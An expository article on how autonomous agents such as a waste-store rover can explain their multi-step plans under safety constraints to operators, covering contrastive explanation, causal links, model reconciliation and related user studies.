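# Explaining the multi-step plans of autonomous agents that act under safety constraints

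## Plans, safety constraints and the people who need explanations

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal that people have set. Planetary rovers and software assistants that run on large language models are both examples. Many agents plan several steps in advance and then carry them out under the supervision of an operator, a person who can approve, correct or stop the agent. To supervise well, the operator has to know why the agent intends to act as it does. Safety constraints make this harder, because an agent that respects them will often choose a plan that looks wasteful to anyone who has forgotten the constraint or never knew of it.

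Research on explaining AI systems was slow to take up agents that follow multi-step plans. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the modern field to a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and notes that many of the early advances concerned systems that make a single decision, such as neural networks that sort inputs into classes. An agent with a plan makes a series of related decisions, each of which may depend on earlier ones, on what the agent now observes and on the situations it expects to reach later.

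### A rover in a nuclear waste store

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a store of steel drums holding low-level radioactive waste. The rover takes radiation readings at fixed waypoints, keeps a set distance from the drums and avoids high-radiation areas if it can. In an invented example, the rover starts at a dock, must take a reading at each of three waypoints, A, B and C, and must return to the dock. Its battery holds 12 units of charge. Driving between the dock and A, A and B, or the dock and C uses 2 units, and driving between B and C, A and C, or the dock and B uses 3. The rover must stay at least 1 metre from every drum, but the aisle between A and B passes within 0.5 metres of a stack.

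| Route | Battery cost | Uses the A–B aisle | Charge left |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock, A, B, C, dock | 9 | yes | 3 |
| dock, B, A, C, dock | 10 | yes | 2 |
| dock, A, C, B, dock | 11 | no | 1 |

Each route costs the same in reverse. The two cheaper ones break the distance rule, so the rover chooses dock, A, C, B, dock at a cost of 11. (It could also return to the dock after A and set out again for B and C, but without a recharge that would use all 12 units.)

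A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The rover's state consists of its position, the readings it has already taken and its remaining charge. Charge is included because the rover can get home from B with 3 units but not with 2. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state, such as driving from A to C. A *plan* is a sequence of actions chosen in advance to reach a goal, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. If a fallen drum blocks the aisle between C and B, the rover must plan again because its plan doesn't cover that situation. A policy would already include an action for the new state, but it would not give the operator a list of the steps to come. A *stage* is a step or group of steps after which the agent observes the result and may revise its plan, such as one drive by the rover and the reading at the end of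 it.

The usual mathematical model for this is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often discounting later rewards.

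Every drive on the invented map has a fixed cost and a certain outcome, which real planners can seldom assume. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) built a planner for a simulated Moon rover modelled on NASA's VIPER mission. Its state records the current waypoint, the sites visited, the length of the path and the time elapsed. Each action picks the next site, and a separate route-finder plans the path there. The time each drive takes is random, because the rover's speed varies with its heading relative to the sun and with mishaps such as wheel slip. Three drillings of 5.5 hours each leave about 7.5 hours of a 24-hour visit for everything else, so time limits the rover's plans as charge does in the waste store.

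### Three kinds of safety constraint

The distance limit applies to every step, so anyone with the map can check it one drive at a time. A breach has a short explanation, such as "this aisle passes within 0.5 metres of a stack, and the limit is 1 metre".

The battery limit of 12 units is a budget for the whole run, and every drive on the map uses far less than that, so no single drive can break it on its own. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a planner can turn a budget into a rule on each step by tracking how much remains. The rover starts with 12 units and has 10 at A, 7 at C, 4 at B and 1 on its return. The total stays within budget exactly when every drive uses no more than the charge left at that moment. A rover that reaches B with 1 unit has obeyed the rule so far but will break it on the next drive, whichever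 way it goes, because every drive from B uses at least 2. An honest explanation of a budget therefore has to mention future steps.

Much of the research applies budgets only on average. The standard model, the constrained Markov decision process, puts a ceiling on the expected cost of a policy. As *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out, such a ceiling gives a statistical guarantee and does not prohibit individual violations. Suppose that wheel slip adds 3 units to the rover's route on one run in twenty. The rover then uses 11.15 units on average, which is under the budget of 12, but on those runs it needs 14 and stops short of the dock.

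A limit on average cost can even make the best policy random. *ProSh* (2025), a paper on safe learning, gives a small example in which the permitted expected cost is 0.5 and the best policy under that limit takes a costly action at random half the time. A hard rule on each step would block the action altogether. If an operator asked why the agent took the action today, the explanation would have to be that the limit allowed a random choice and this was the result.

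A limit on the probability of harm avoids some of this trouble. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) require the agent to remain in a set of safe states for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the designers will tolerate. In their robotics example, δ limits the chance of hitting an obstacle at any point in an episode. They show that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. The slipping rover illustrates the difference, since it passes the average battery test but falls far short of the probability requirement if δ is 1%.

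It is hard to calculate whether a plan meets such a limit, and Wachi and colleagues report that most work on these limits relies on approximations or special assumptions. One common approximation adds up the risk of each step, because the chance that something goes wrong can never exceed that sum. If each of the rover's four drives has a 0.25% chance of drifting too close to a drum, the whole run has at most a 1% chance. But the sum overstates the risk when mishaps tend to occur together, as they would if one faulty sensor caused all of them. A planner that relies on the sum may therefore reject a route whose true risk is acceptable. When an agent rejects a route as too risky, an operator who wants to overrule it needs to know whether the risk itself exceeds the limit or only a cautious estimate of it does.

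### Who asks, and what they ask

In Luckcuck and colleagues' example, an operator and a nuclear inspector ask different questions about the same rover. The rover leaves A for B, detects an obstacle and diverts to C, and the operator asks why it went to C instead of B. The answer is in the agent's record of what it sensed and decided. The inspector asks why the rover can't go to a waypoint X that is too close to a drum. The rover has never tried to go there, so there is no record to consult. The proposed architecture instead does a dry run, passing the instruction to the agent's reasoning without carrying it out, and reports whatever blocks it. The inspector wants to know whether the agent would ever choose to break a rule, and even a hundred patrols without incident can't establish that.

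An accident investigator needs to know what happened and why. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that grades a robot's records for this purpose. At level 2, the robot keeps a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions, level 4 the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 tools that let investigators visualise the log. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for plans. A level 3 log would show that the rover chose C after A, but the investigator would have to guess whether the cause was the stack, the battery or a fault. *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, from the IEEE Standards Association, reports that the simple data recorders in driverless cars involved in accidents showed what went wrong but not why.

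An agent's actions also affect people who neither run it nor examine it. A worker in the waste store may ask what the rover recorded as it passed, or why its patrol missed the leak beside her bench. Winfield and colleagues cover part of this under the heading of the wider public and bystanders. For this group, the draft standard first requires a machine to identify itself as a machine, then addresses information about the data it collects. The worker's second question goes beyond this, and some laws on automated decisions now address questions of that kind.

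The audience affects length and detail as well as content. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that an operator in an emergency may need a terser answer, because reading takes time that could be spent averting the danger. However, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) finds that end-users, builders and policymakers of generative AI want much the same from transparency but differ in how much of it they get. Across 13 features, the average gap between need and practice was 35 points for end-users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. Generative AI tools are very different from nuclear rovers, but the pattern is still grounds for caution about giving operators thin explanations on the assumption that they don't want the reasons.

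### What an explanation can be about

Baier and colleagues distinguish three objects of explanation, and a single question can be about any of them. The first is the decision sequence and the factors that led to it. For example, the rover's operator learns that C comes before B because the direct aisle from A to B is too narrow. The second is the algorithm, which in the rover's case compares whole routes, discards those that break a constraint and keeps the best of the rest. An engineer may need that explanation, but most operators will not. The third is the environment as the agent represents it, which for the rover means its map. If someone moved the stack yesterday and nobody updated the map, the detour is pointless even though the planner has worked correctly and the stated reason for the route is the real one. The operator could notice that the map was out of date only if the explanation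 showed the map.

Most methods for explaining single decisions address none of these very well. Input attribution, for instance, scores how strongly each input influenced one output. Baier and colleagues object that, when applied to an agent, it may show which features led to an action but not how that action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

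The rover example shows how serious this problem is. The rover's first action is to drive from the dock to A, which is also the first step of the forbidden 9-unit tour. Suppose an attribution method correctly reports that position and charge mattered most for that drive. The operator still can't tell whether the rover will turn towards C or go straight down the aisle past the stack, which is the only thing about the drive worth worrying about. Running the method again at A and at C would list the influential inputs for every stage but would still omit how the stages are related: the rover takes the less efficient drive to C because it must reach B without using the aisle, and it will have enough charge to get home from B.

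The world can also change while an agent is acting on its plan. Baier and colleagues ask how an agent should account for events that its model left out, and for its own changes of plan. If the rover abandons the drive from C to B because a drum has fallen, an explanation of the original plan is out of date. The operator needs to know what changed and what the rover will do next.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

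Writers on this subject use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explanation" loosely, some of them as synonyms, but the distinctions are useful. Transparency, as Winfield and colleagues define it for the draft standard, is a transfer of honest and relevant information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder, in a form that means something to that person. A published map of the waste store or a readable log would count. Interpretability is a property of the model itself, the degree to which a person can draw conclusions about its behaviour by examining it. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) use the word in roughly this sense in *Automated Rationale Generation*. The rover's planner is highly interpretable, because anyone can add up three routes by hand. An explanation is an answer to somebody's question, and people can produce one, true or not, for a system that is neither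 transparent nor interpretable.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the process that produced the decision. Earlier work had often conflated the two qualities, but an explanation can have either without the other.

Ehsan and colleagues openly set out to generate plausible explanations. They asked people to play Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and to say aloud after each move why they had made it. A neural network then learned to produce similar sentences for the moves of a software agent. Because the network learned from people's reasons for their own moves, its fluent sentences do not necessarily reveal how the agent decided, as Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge. One version of the network worked from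 a small window around the frog, which was enough for a learning agent to play well. A second version used the entire board and wrote longer, more strategic rationales. Participants tended to prefer the detailed rationales, even though these could mention parts of the board that an agent with the small window never considered.

This hardly matters in a game, but it can matter in a waste store. Suppose the operator asks why the rover went to A first and is told that it visits the nearest waypoint first. That explanation is false, though it sounds right because no waypoint is closer to the dock than A. The planner compares whole routes. It found two that cost 11 and obey the distance rule, one the reverse of the other, and took the first on its list. An operator who believed the false explanation would expect the rover to go from A to its nearest neighbour, B, through the aisle it must not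 enter. She might stop a safe run or conclude that the distance rule had been switched off. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. It also cites studies in which people found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that users' better performance with an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights bear no relation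 to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other, and they recommend that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Evaluations should also state what explanations are tested against. Ho and colleagues attached a language model to their Moon rover planner so that scientists could question its routes. They found 90.9% of the answers faithful to the planner's outputs, nearly 65% better than the same model without access to the planner's tools. That is a good result for a team that wants correct figures for time and risk. But the model was instructed not to discuss reward functions or the simulated futures that the planner compares, so the measure covers what the plan contains and what would follow from it. An answer could agree with every output and still be wrong about why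 the search preferred that plan.

For neural networks, there is no agreed way to check the process itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same model. The waste-store rover is easier to check, because one can change a supposed reason and run the planner again. Without the distance rule, the planner returns the 9-unit tour through the A–B aisle, so the rule affected the choice. With the rule restored and a battery of 20 units instead of 12, it returns the same 11-unit route as before, so it would have been wrong to blame the detour on the battery's capacity, though that explanation would have sounded reasonable to most operators.

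## Why this step and not another

Rerunning a planner with one condition changed can produce an explanation as well as check one. An operator who points to a single step may ask what it is for, or why the agent didn't do something else. Planning research has a separate method for each question, and both methods require a planner with an explicit model of its actions.

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) list six questions that a planner should be able to answer. They warn that restating the algorithm's steps in plain language doesn't give the questioner what they need, and that the answer "because it got me closer to the goal" only states the obvious.

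| Question | What an answer has to supply | Example from the waste store |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The later step that this one makes possible, or a comparison with an unstated alternative | Why drive to C? |
| Why didn't you do something else? | A flaw in the alternative, or a demonstration that it is no better | Why not straight from A to B? |
| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | A comparison on a stated measure | Why is this better than starting with C? |
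| Why can't you do that? | The condition that fails, or a proof that no plan exists | Why can't you use the A–B aisle? |
| Why do you need to replan now? | The fact that the plan relied on and that no longer holds | Why have you turned back at C? |
| Why don't you need to replan now? | The reason that a surprise leaves the remaining steps intact | Why carry on after that wheel slip? |

### The role of a step in the plan

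A *causal link* connects an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs that fact. For example, the rover's drive from A to C is linked to the reading at C because the rover must be at C to take it. The plan's *validation structure* is the complete set of these links, connecting every condition of every action, and every goal, to the earlier action or starting fact that supplies it. A well-known way to answer "why is this action in the plan?" is to follow the links forward from the action to a goal and report the chain (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*).

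Such chains are most useful when cause and effect are far apart. Fox and colleagues mention a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this to keep the supply within thermal limits during the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. Someone reading the plan in order could easily miss the connection.

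But a causal link can justify a bad step as easily as a good one. In the forbidden 9-unit tour, causal links justify the drive from A to B because it puts the rover at B, where it must take a reading. If the modeller makes 1 metre of clearance a condition of every drive, the validation structure will show that each drive in the chosen plan is permitted. It still won't explain why the rover went to C first, because the links describe only that plan.

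### The operator's alternative as a constraint

A *contrastive explanation* answers "why this rather than that?", and the *foil* is the alternative the questioner has in mind. Fox and colleagues proposed following the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the operator's action there and letting the planner work out the rest. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) builds this idea into a wrapper around an ordinary planner. The wrapper turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the model and runs the same planner again. It then checks the new plan against the original model, shows the two plans side by side and accepts further questions about either. Cashmore and colleagues consider the check essential because people who have verified one model will not accept an explanation based on another.

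In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) worked out constraints for seven types of question and wrote them in the planner's own language. To force an action into the plan, for instance, they add a marker fact that becomes true when the action happens and make that fact part of the goal, so the planner can't reach the goal without the action. Other constraints ban an action, reverse the order of two actions or confine one to a time window.

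Suppose the rover's operator asks "why not start with C?" The constraint forces the rover to drive from the dock to C first, and the planner's best route is then dock, C, B, dock, A, dock. This route obeys the distance rule but uses all 12 units, so the operator learns that her alternative is possible but would leave nothing in reserve. If she asks why the rover visits C before B, the planner reverses the tour, which still uses 11 units. The planner should tell her that the order makes no difference, since Fox and colleagues accept "no worse than yours" as an answer.

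For the question "Why not straight from A to B?", the constraint keeps the first drive and requires the second to go from A to B. Every drive requires enough clearance, so the planner finds no plan. The cause is easy to recover because a plan checker can report that the drive needs 1 metre of clearance and the aisle allows 0.5. (The explanation is much harder to find when each action is permitted on its own but the goal is still out of reach.) The operator now knows the rule, but she has seen no alternative route and can't tell how much better the plan could be without the rule.

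Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, offer a way round this. Their "policies" are rules of conduct that the agent can break at a penalty, so the planner can return the forbidden alternative along with the name of the rule it breaks. They tried this on a month's rota for hospital nurses. When a user asked why a nurse called Zelda had Saturday 3 February off, the program banned that day off, planned again and found a 3-point penalty for ignoring her preference for free Saturdays. It then gave that preference as the explanation.

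With the distance rule treated this way, the rover's planner returns the plan dock, A, B, C, dock. The first four rows below follow Cashmore and colleagues' format for comparing plans, and the last row comes from the penalty.

| | The operator's alternative compared with the rover's plan |
|---|---|
| Kept | dock to A |
| Removed | A to C, C to B, B to dock |
| Added | A to B, B to C, C to dock |
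| Battery cost | 9 units instead of 11 |
| Rule broken | 1-metre distance, in the A–B aisle |

Without the last row, the forbidden route would look better. A safety limit should be soft only in this hypothetical run, because in the real plan a large enough saving could outweigh the penalty. The comparison also assumes that the map is right and the operator accepts it.

A new plan can satisfy the constraint without giving the user the comparison they wanted. In Cashmore and colleagues' warehouse example, a user asks why a robot called Tom drives away from a shelf without picking up the pallet there. In the new plan, Tom lifts the pallet and puts it straight back, and a second robot delivers it as before. This plan takes 23.5 time units, compared with 20.0 for the original. The user gets the intended comparison, 21.5 against 20.0, only after a second constraint requires Tom to unload the pallet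 at its destination.

Krarup and colleagues tried to prevent such pointless actions by requiring a chain of causal links from the forced action to a goal. They tested this on the question of why Tom doesn't prepare a certain shelf. In the resulting plan, Tom prepares the shelf, sets a pallet down on it, picks the pallet up again and carries it to its proper destination, taking 29.0 time units in all. The plan meets the causal-link requirement, but the detour to the shelf still serves no purpose.

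The comparison also depends on where replanning starts. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) gives an example in which a user asks why two trucks deliver two packages when one would do, and suggests loading the first package onto the other truck. When the planner started again from the beginning, it swapped the packages and still used both trucks. When it kept the earlier steps and replanned from the suggested action, it used one truck. But in a version where one driver starts far away, keeping the earlier steps also kept his long walk to a truck he didn't need to drive, and the deliveries took 186 time units. When the planner replanned the earlier steps too, they took 104. An operator who saw only the 186-unit plan would overrate the agent's original plan.

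### Beliefs, logs and dry runs

An agent can also justify its steps without searching for alternatives. In the architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues described in a paper written in 2022 and posted in 2026, a *belief-desire-intention agent* makes the waste-store rover's high-level decisions. Its beliefs are what it holds true about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Designers write plans in advance, and the agent selects one based on its beliefs and follows it until new information triggers another. Neural networks are used for narrower tasks, such as classifying camera images.

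The agent sits beside an "Explainer", and all of the system's information passes through these two components or is copied to them. To explain a past action, the Explainer looks up the sensor reading, the belief that the agent formed from it and the plan that the belief triggered. To explain a refusal, it requests a dry run of the instruction. Existing agents would probably have to be modified to support dry runs, because the Explainer has to find the plan that matches the instruction and start the agent's reasoning from outside the agent. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented the design. They expect it to let engineers use existing tools to prove properties of such an agent's program before it controls a robot.

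The operator can use the log to answer "why not straight from A to B?" only if the rover considered and rejected that aisle during the patrol. Otherwise the operator needs a dry run, which would show the 0.5-metre clearance much as the plan checker did.

A dry run can miss problems that arise later. Suppose the rover has started with C, has 10 units left, and an inspector asks whether it would now drive to A. The aisle is wide enough and the drive uses 3 units, so a dry run of this drive alone shows no problem. But the rover would reach A with 7 units, and every permitted way to visit B and then get home uses at least 8. To refuse, the agent would have to plan to the end of the patrol, or its designers would have to write that calculation into the conditions of its plans.

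### Does every why-question have a foil?

The theory behind the contrastive method comes largely from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences. Miller argues that "Why P?" always means "Why P rather than Q?", even if nobody mentions Q, which is called the foil. His main reason is that people tend to ask about things that surprise them, and a surprised person was expecting something else. Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

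If Miller is right, the agent's task becomes easier, because it can leave out everything that fact and foil have in common, and the foil shows which part of the situation the questioner hasn't understood. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a full answer cites causes of what happened and causes that would have produced the foil but were absent. The rover would therefore answer that the A–C aisle is wide enough and the A–B aisle is not.

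Showing two plans side by side does not explain why the agent chose one over the other. Miller complains that most systems accept contrastive questions without working out the difference between the two cases. In a trial by Krarup and colleagues, people who saw the differences between plans highlighted were more satisfied than people who saw only the plans, but some still asked for the rules and logic behind each decision.

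Miller also reports a dissenting view from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions have no foil. In their view, people ask these questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and the right answer is an unbroken causal chain. A chain of causal links is such an answer, and Cashmore and colleagues concede that it may serve better than a contrast when a user wants to understand how the steps of a plan fit together.

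Lipton, a philosopher whose work Miller draws on, also showed that answering "why P rather than not P?" means listing all the causes of P. Reading every "why P?" this way supplies a default foil, but the claim that a foil always exists is little help to an agent that can't tell which one the operator has in mind. Philosophers still disagree about the claim itself. Victor Gijsbers argues that nothing substantial divides the two camps once contrastive and non-contrastive explanation are properly related, whereas *Why understanding-why is contrastive* (2021) defends the contrastive view because whether someone counts as understanding why depends on the alternatives under consideration.

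Evidence of what people ask is more useful to designers. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions, of which 151 fitted their seven contrastive types. This is weaker support for Miller than it appears, because 75 of the 151 were of the type "why is this action in the plan, rather than not in it?", whose foil is the bare negation that Lipton found unhelpful.

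A larger collection, *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), contains 1,893 questions about household robots from 100 people, ranging from simple task details to what the robot would do in hypothetical situations. People asked less often how a robot would handle difficult situations and make sure it behaved correctly, but they ranked those questions the most important. The inspector's question about Waypoint X is of this kind, so a system that answers only questions about the current plan would leave out much of what matters for safety.

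### Four difficult cases

An operator who asks "why go to C?" may mean "rather than to B", "rather than home" or "rather than leaving C out today". An explanation from causal links is the same each time, that the rover must take a reading at C, and it helps only if she meant the third. The contrastive method can't start until someone picks a foil. Interviews with designers in *Questioning the AI* (2020) point to the same obstacle, that the outcome the user expected is often not available to the system. The simplest remedy is to ask the operator. If she knows only that the patrol takes "too long", she can try one constraint after another until she sees what takes the time. Participants in Krarup and colleagues' trial who had the full system asked about five questions each, over 24 minutes. That may be acceptable before a patrol, but it is far too slow in an emergency.

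Steps that only gather information are hard to explain with either method. Suppose the rover stops at C and uses half a unit of charge to look down the aisle to B for fallen drums. A modeller can create a causal link by making "the rover has checked the aisle" a condition of the drive, much as Cashmore and colleagues' warehouse robots must scan a shelf before they store anything on it. But the link then contains only the modeller's rule, not the reason for it. The contrastive method does worse. If the operator asks "why stop to look?", a planner that assumes a clear aisle returns the same route without the stop, using half a unit less charge, so the look appears to be a waste. Looking helps on patrols when a drum has fallen, so a fair comparison has to cover both possibilities and their probabilities.

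Both methods have trouble with plans that have hundreds of steps. A causal chain may become too long to read, although researchers have found ways to shorten it. Two long plans may also differ in many places that have nothing to do with the question, and Cashmore and colleagues expect that users will need some kind of summary. The search for an alternative plan worked fairly well in Krarup and colleagues' tests on standard planning problems. It typically added less than 4 seconds of planning time, and the planner failed to solve 86 of 840 constrained problems within the time limit, which was 3 minutes for most. Some of the constraints led to better plans than the original. In those cases, the answer to "why not do it my way?" is that the operator's way was better and the planner failed to find it.

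A search that runs out of time can also produce a false explanation. When a user asked why a nurse called Howard wasn't on a particular day shift, Merhout and Inclezan's program stopped searching after 5 seconds, before it had finished, and used the latest schedule it had found. It still told the user that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which an unfinished search cannot establish, and added that other schedules might break different rules. Of the 12 people who judged the explanations, five wanted more information about Howard's case and three wanted more about another case, Zelda's.

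Causal links are most useful when an agent revises its plan midway. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose software lists the fixed facts that its planned actions depend on and raises an alarm if one of them changes. At time 215 of a mission, the vehicle observed that two waypoints were not connected after all, though its plan included a trip between them at time 401. Long before the vehicle would have reached the obstacle, the broken link explained why it had to replan by identifying the mistaken fact and the step that depended on it. The same list can answer the sixth question in the table, since a surprise that affects nothing on the list is usually no reason to replan.

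Some changes of plan involve no broken link. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) points out that robots meet unexpected opportunities to improve a plan. If someone clears the stack from the A–B aisle while the rover is on its way to A, the old route still works, and the only reason to switch is that the new route takes 9 units instead of 11. Timing can also complicate an explanation. The system in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) inserts corrections into a plan and keeps the steps they don't affect, while the robot carries on with other actions. Explaining such a correction has to start from the steps that remain when the correction takes effect, which may be fewer than when the robot noticed the problem.

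The operator often needs both methods. Suppose a drum falls in the aisle between C and B when the rover is at C with 7 units left, and the rover heads for the dock without visiting B. The broken link explains why the rover gave up the drive to B, but not why it didn't reach B by way of the dock, which the operator may well ask next. To answer that, the planner has to add "still visit B" as a constraint. It then finds that the trip from C to the dock, on to B and back would use 8 units, one more than the rover has.

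## When operator and agent have different models of the task

Comparing two plans explains little if the operator and the agent disagree about the facts. Suppose someone stacked the drums beside the A–B aisle last week and the operator's map doesn't show them. She knows the 1-metre rule, but on her map the 9-unit tour through that aisle obeys it, so the rover's 11-unit route looks like a mistake. She could study any number of alternative plans without learning about the drums.

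*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that an explanation should supply the fact the operator is missing. In *model reconciliation*, the agent keeps its plan and corrects the operator's model of the task until the plan makes sense to her. The paper criticizes earlier systems for explaining plans in terms of the planner's own model, which helps only a listener who already shares that model. The contrastive method, which Krarup and colleagues call model restriction, changes the agent's model rather than the operator's.

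### The smallest sufficient correction

A planning model consists of the starting facts, the goal, and the available actions with their conditions, effects and costs. Let R be the agent's model and H the operator's. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if π doesn't work in M, and let Best(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. The agent chose π because C(π, R) = Best(R). The plan puzzles the operator if C(π, H) is greater than Best(H), because she can then think of a better plan.

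An explanation E is a set of corrections to H. It is *complete* if

C(π, H + E) = Best(H + E),

which means that the corrected model contains no better plan than π. Each correction adds or deletes one statement, such as a starting fact or a condition of an action, and each must bring H closer to R, so the agent may not invent facts. The smallest set that passes the test is the *minimally complete explanation*.

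On the operator's map, the rover's route costs 11 and the best route costs 9. Adding the stack to her map rules out the two cheaper routes, which both use the A–B aisle, so the lowest possible cost rises to 11, matching the rover's route. The presence of the stack is enough to explain the rover's choice, and the operator can check it with a camera.

The planner finds this fact by searching through models instead of routes. Starting from H, it tries each correction alone, then every pair, and so on, solving the planning problem again for each corrected model. It stops at the first model in which π is optimal. Two other methods are quicker. The agent can list every difference between R and H, which is always complete but may be long. It can also list only the differences that concern actions in the plan, but for the rover that list is empty because the plan never uses the aisle with the stack.

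### Facts that the operator learns later

A minimal explanation can fail when the operator learns another fact. Suppose a second corridor between A and B also has a path cost of 2 units. The operator believes a locked door blocks it. The door is actually open, but the corridor is highly radioactive, and the rover's model forbids driving there. The operator now lacks three facts.

| Facts the operator has been told | Cost of the best route in her model | Does the 11-unit plan look optimal? |
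|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | no |
| Stack | 11 | yes |
| Open door | 9 | no |
| Radiation | 9 | no |
| Stack, open door | 9 | no |
| Stack, radiation | 11 | yes |
| Open door, radiation | 9 | no |
| All three | 11 | yes |

The search stops at the second row, and the rover mentions only the stack. A week later, a colleague tells the operator that the door is open. Her model now matches the fifth row, in which the second corridor allows a 9-unit tour, and the explanation she accepted no longer accounts for the rover's plan. She may conclude that the rover is wasting charge, or send it through the corridor herself.

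Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if it stays complete no matter which of the remaining differences the operator learns later. The smallest monotonic explanation for the rover consists of the stack and the radiation. Once the operator knows both facts, the explanation stays complete even if she learns about the open door.

The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from R, where the operator has all three facts, and removing them one at a time. Removing the stack or the radiation makes a better route appear, so the search marks both as necessary and skips any larger set of removals that includes either. Removing the fact that the door is open does not have this effect, so the explanation consists of the stack and the radiation.

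In the original example, a robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this sees the tuck as wasted effort. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate crouch, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. The monotonic explanation is instead that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

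Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on three standard planning problems, using operator models made by deleting conditions and effects at random. In a block-stacking problem with 10 differences, minimally complete explanations needed two or three corrections and monotonic ones needed three to five. In a delivery problem with five differences, both kinds needed four or five, so few corrections could be left out. The searches were slow. In the block-stacking problem, the minimal search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to nearly two hours with 10. Ten differences give 1,024 possible models, and the planner may have to solve a new problem for each one the search visits.

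Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) point out in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that if the operator asks about one particular alternative, the corrections only have to make the agent's plan feasible and better than that alternative. They also relax the assumption that the operator can find the best plan in her own model, by allowing the agent's plan to be slightly worse than the best. This is realistic, but in the waste store, an operator who ignores a difference of 2 units will accept the 11-unit route without any explanation and won't learn about the stack.

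### A test with people

The theory predicts when people will want an explanation and which explanations will satisfy them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) tested both predictions in a study with the same main title. They used a mock search-and-rescue task in which a robot inside a damaged building has a newer map than its commander outside.

First, 22 participants played the robot. Each had to justify 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve participants only had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently produce minimal explanations, but they don't seem to prefer them when they aren't asked to be brief. Participants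 also agreed more readily that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments, some of which compared the costs of particular routes. Because participants had to mark maps, the study can't show whether they would have chosen this form of explanation themselves.

Then 27 people played the commander. Each saw up to 12 routes and had to decide whether each route was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues report that those who asked were overwhelmingly right about the route afterwards. But participants asked about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their own map, and in around 40% of cases where their map contained a better route, they didn't ask.

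The first figure comes from only 40 cases, and the scoring encouraged caution. The second figure matters more for safety. If the rover waited for questions, it would leave many of its operator's false beliefs uncorrected, because she often wouldn't notice that the plan conflicted with them. The study doesn't show whether these explanations help people reject a bad plan, because the robot could follow every route in the game.

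### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

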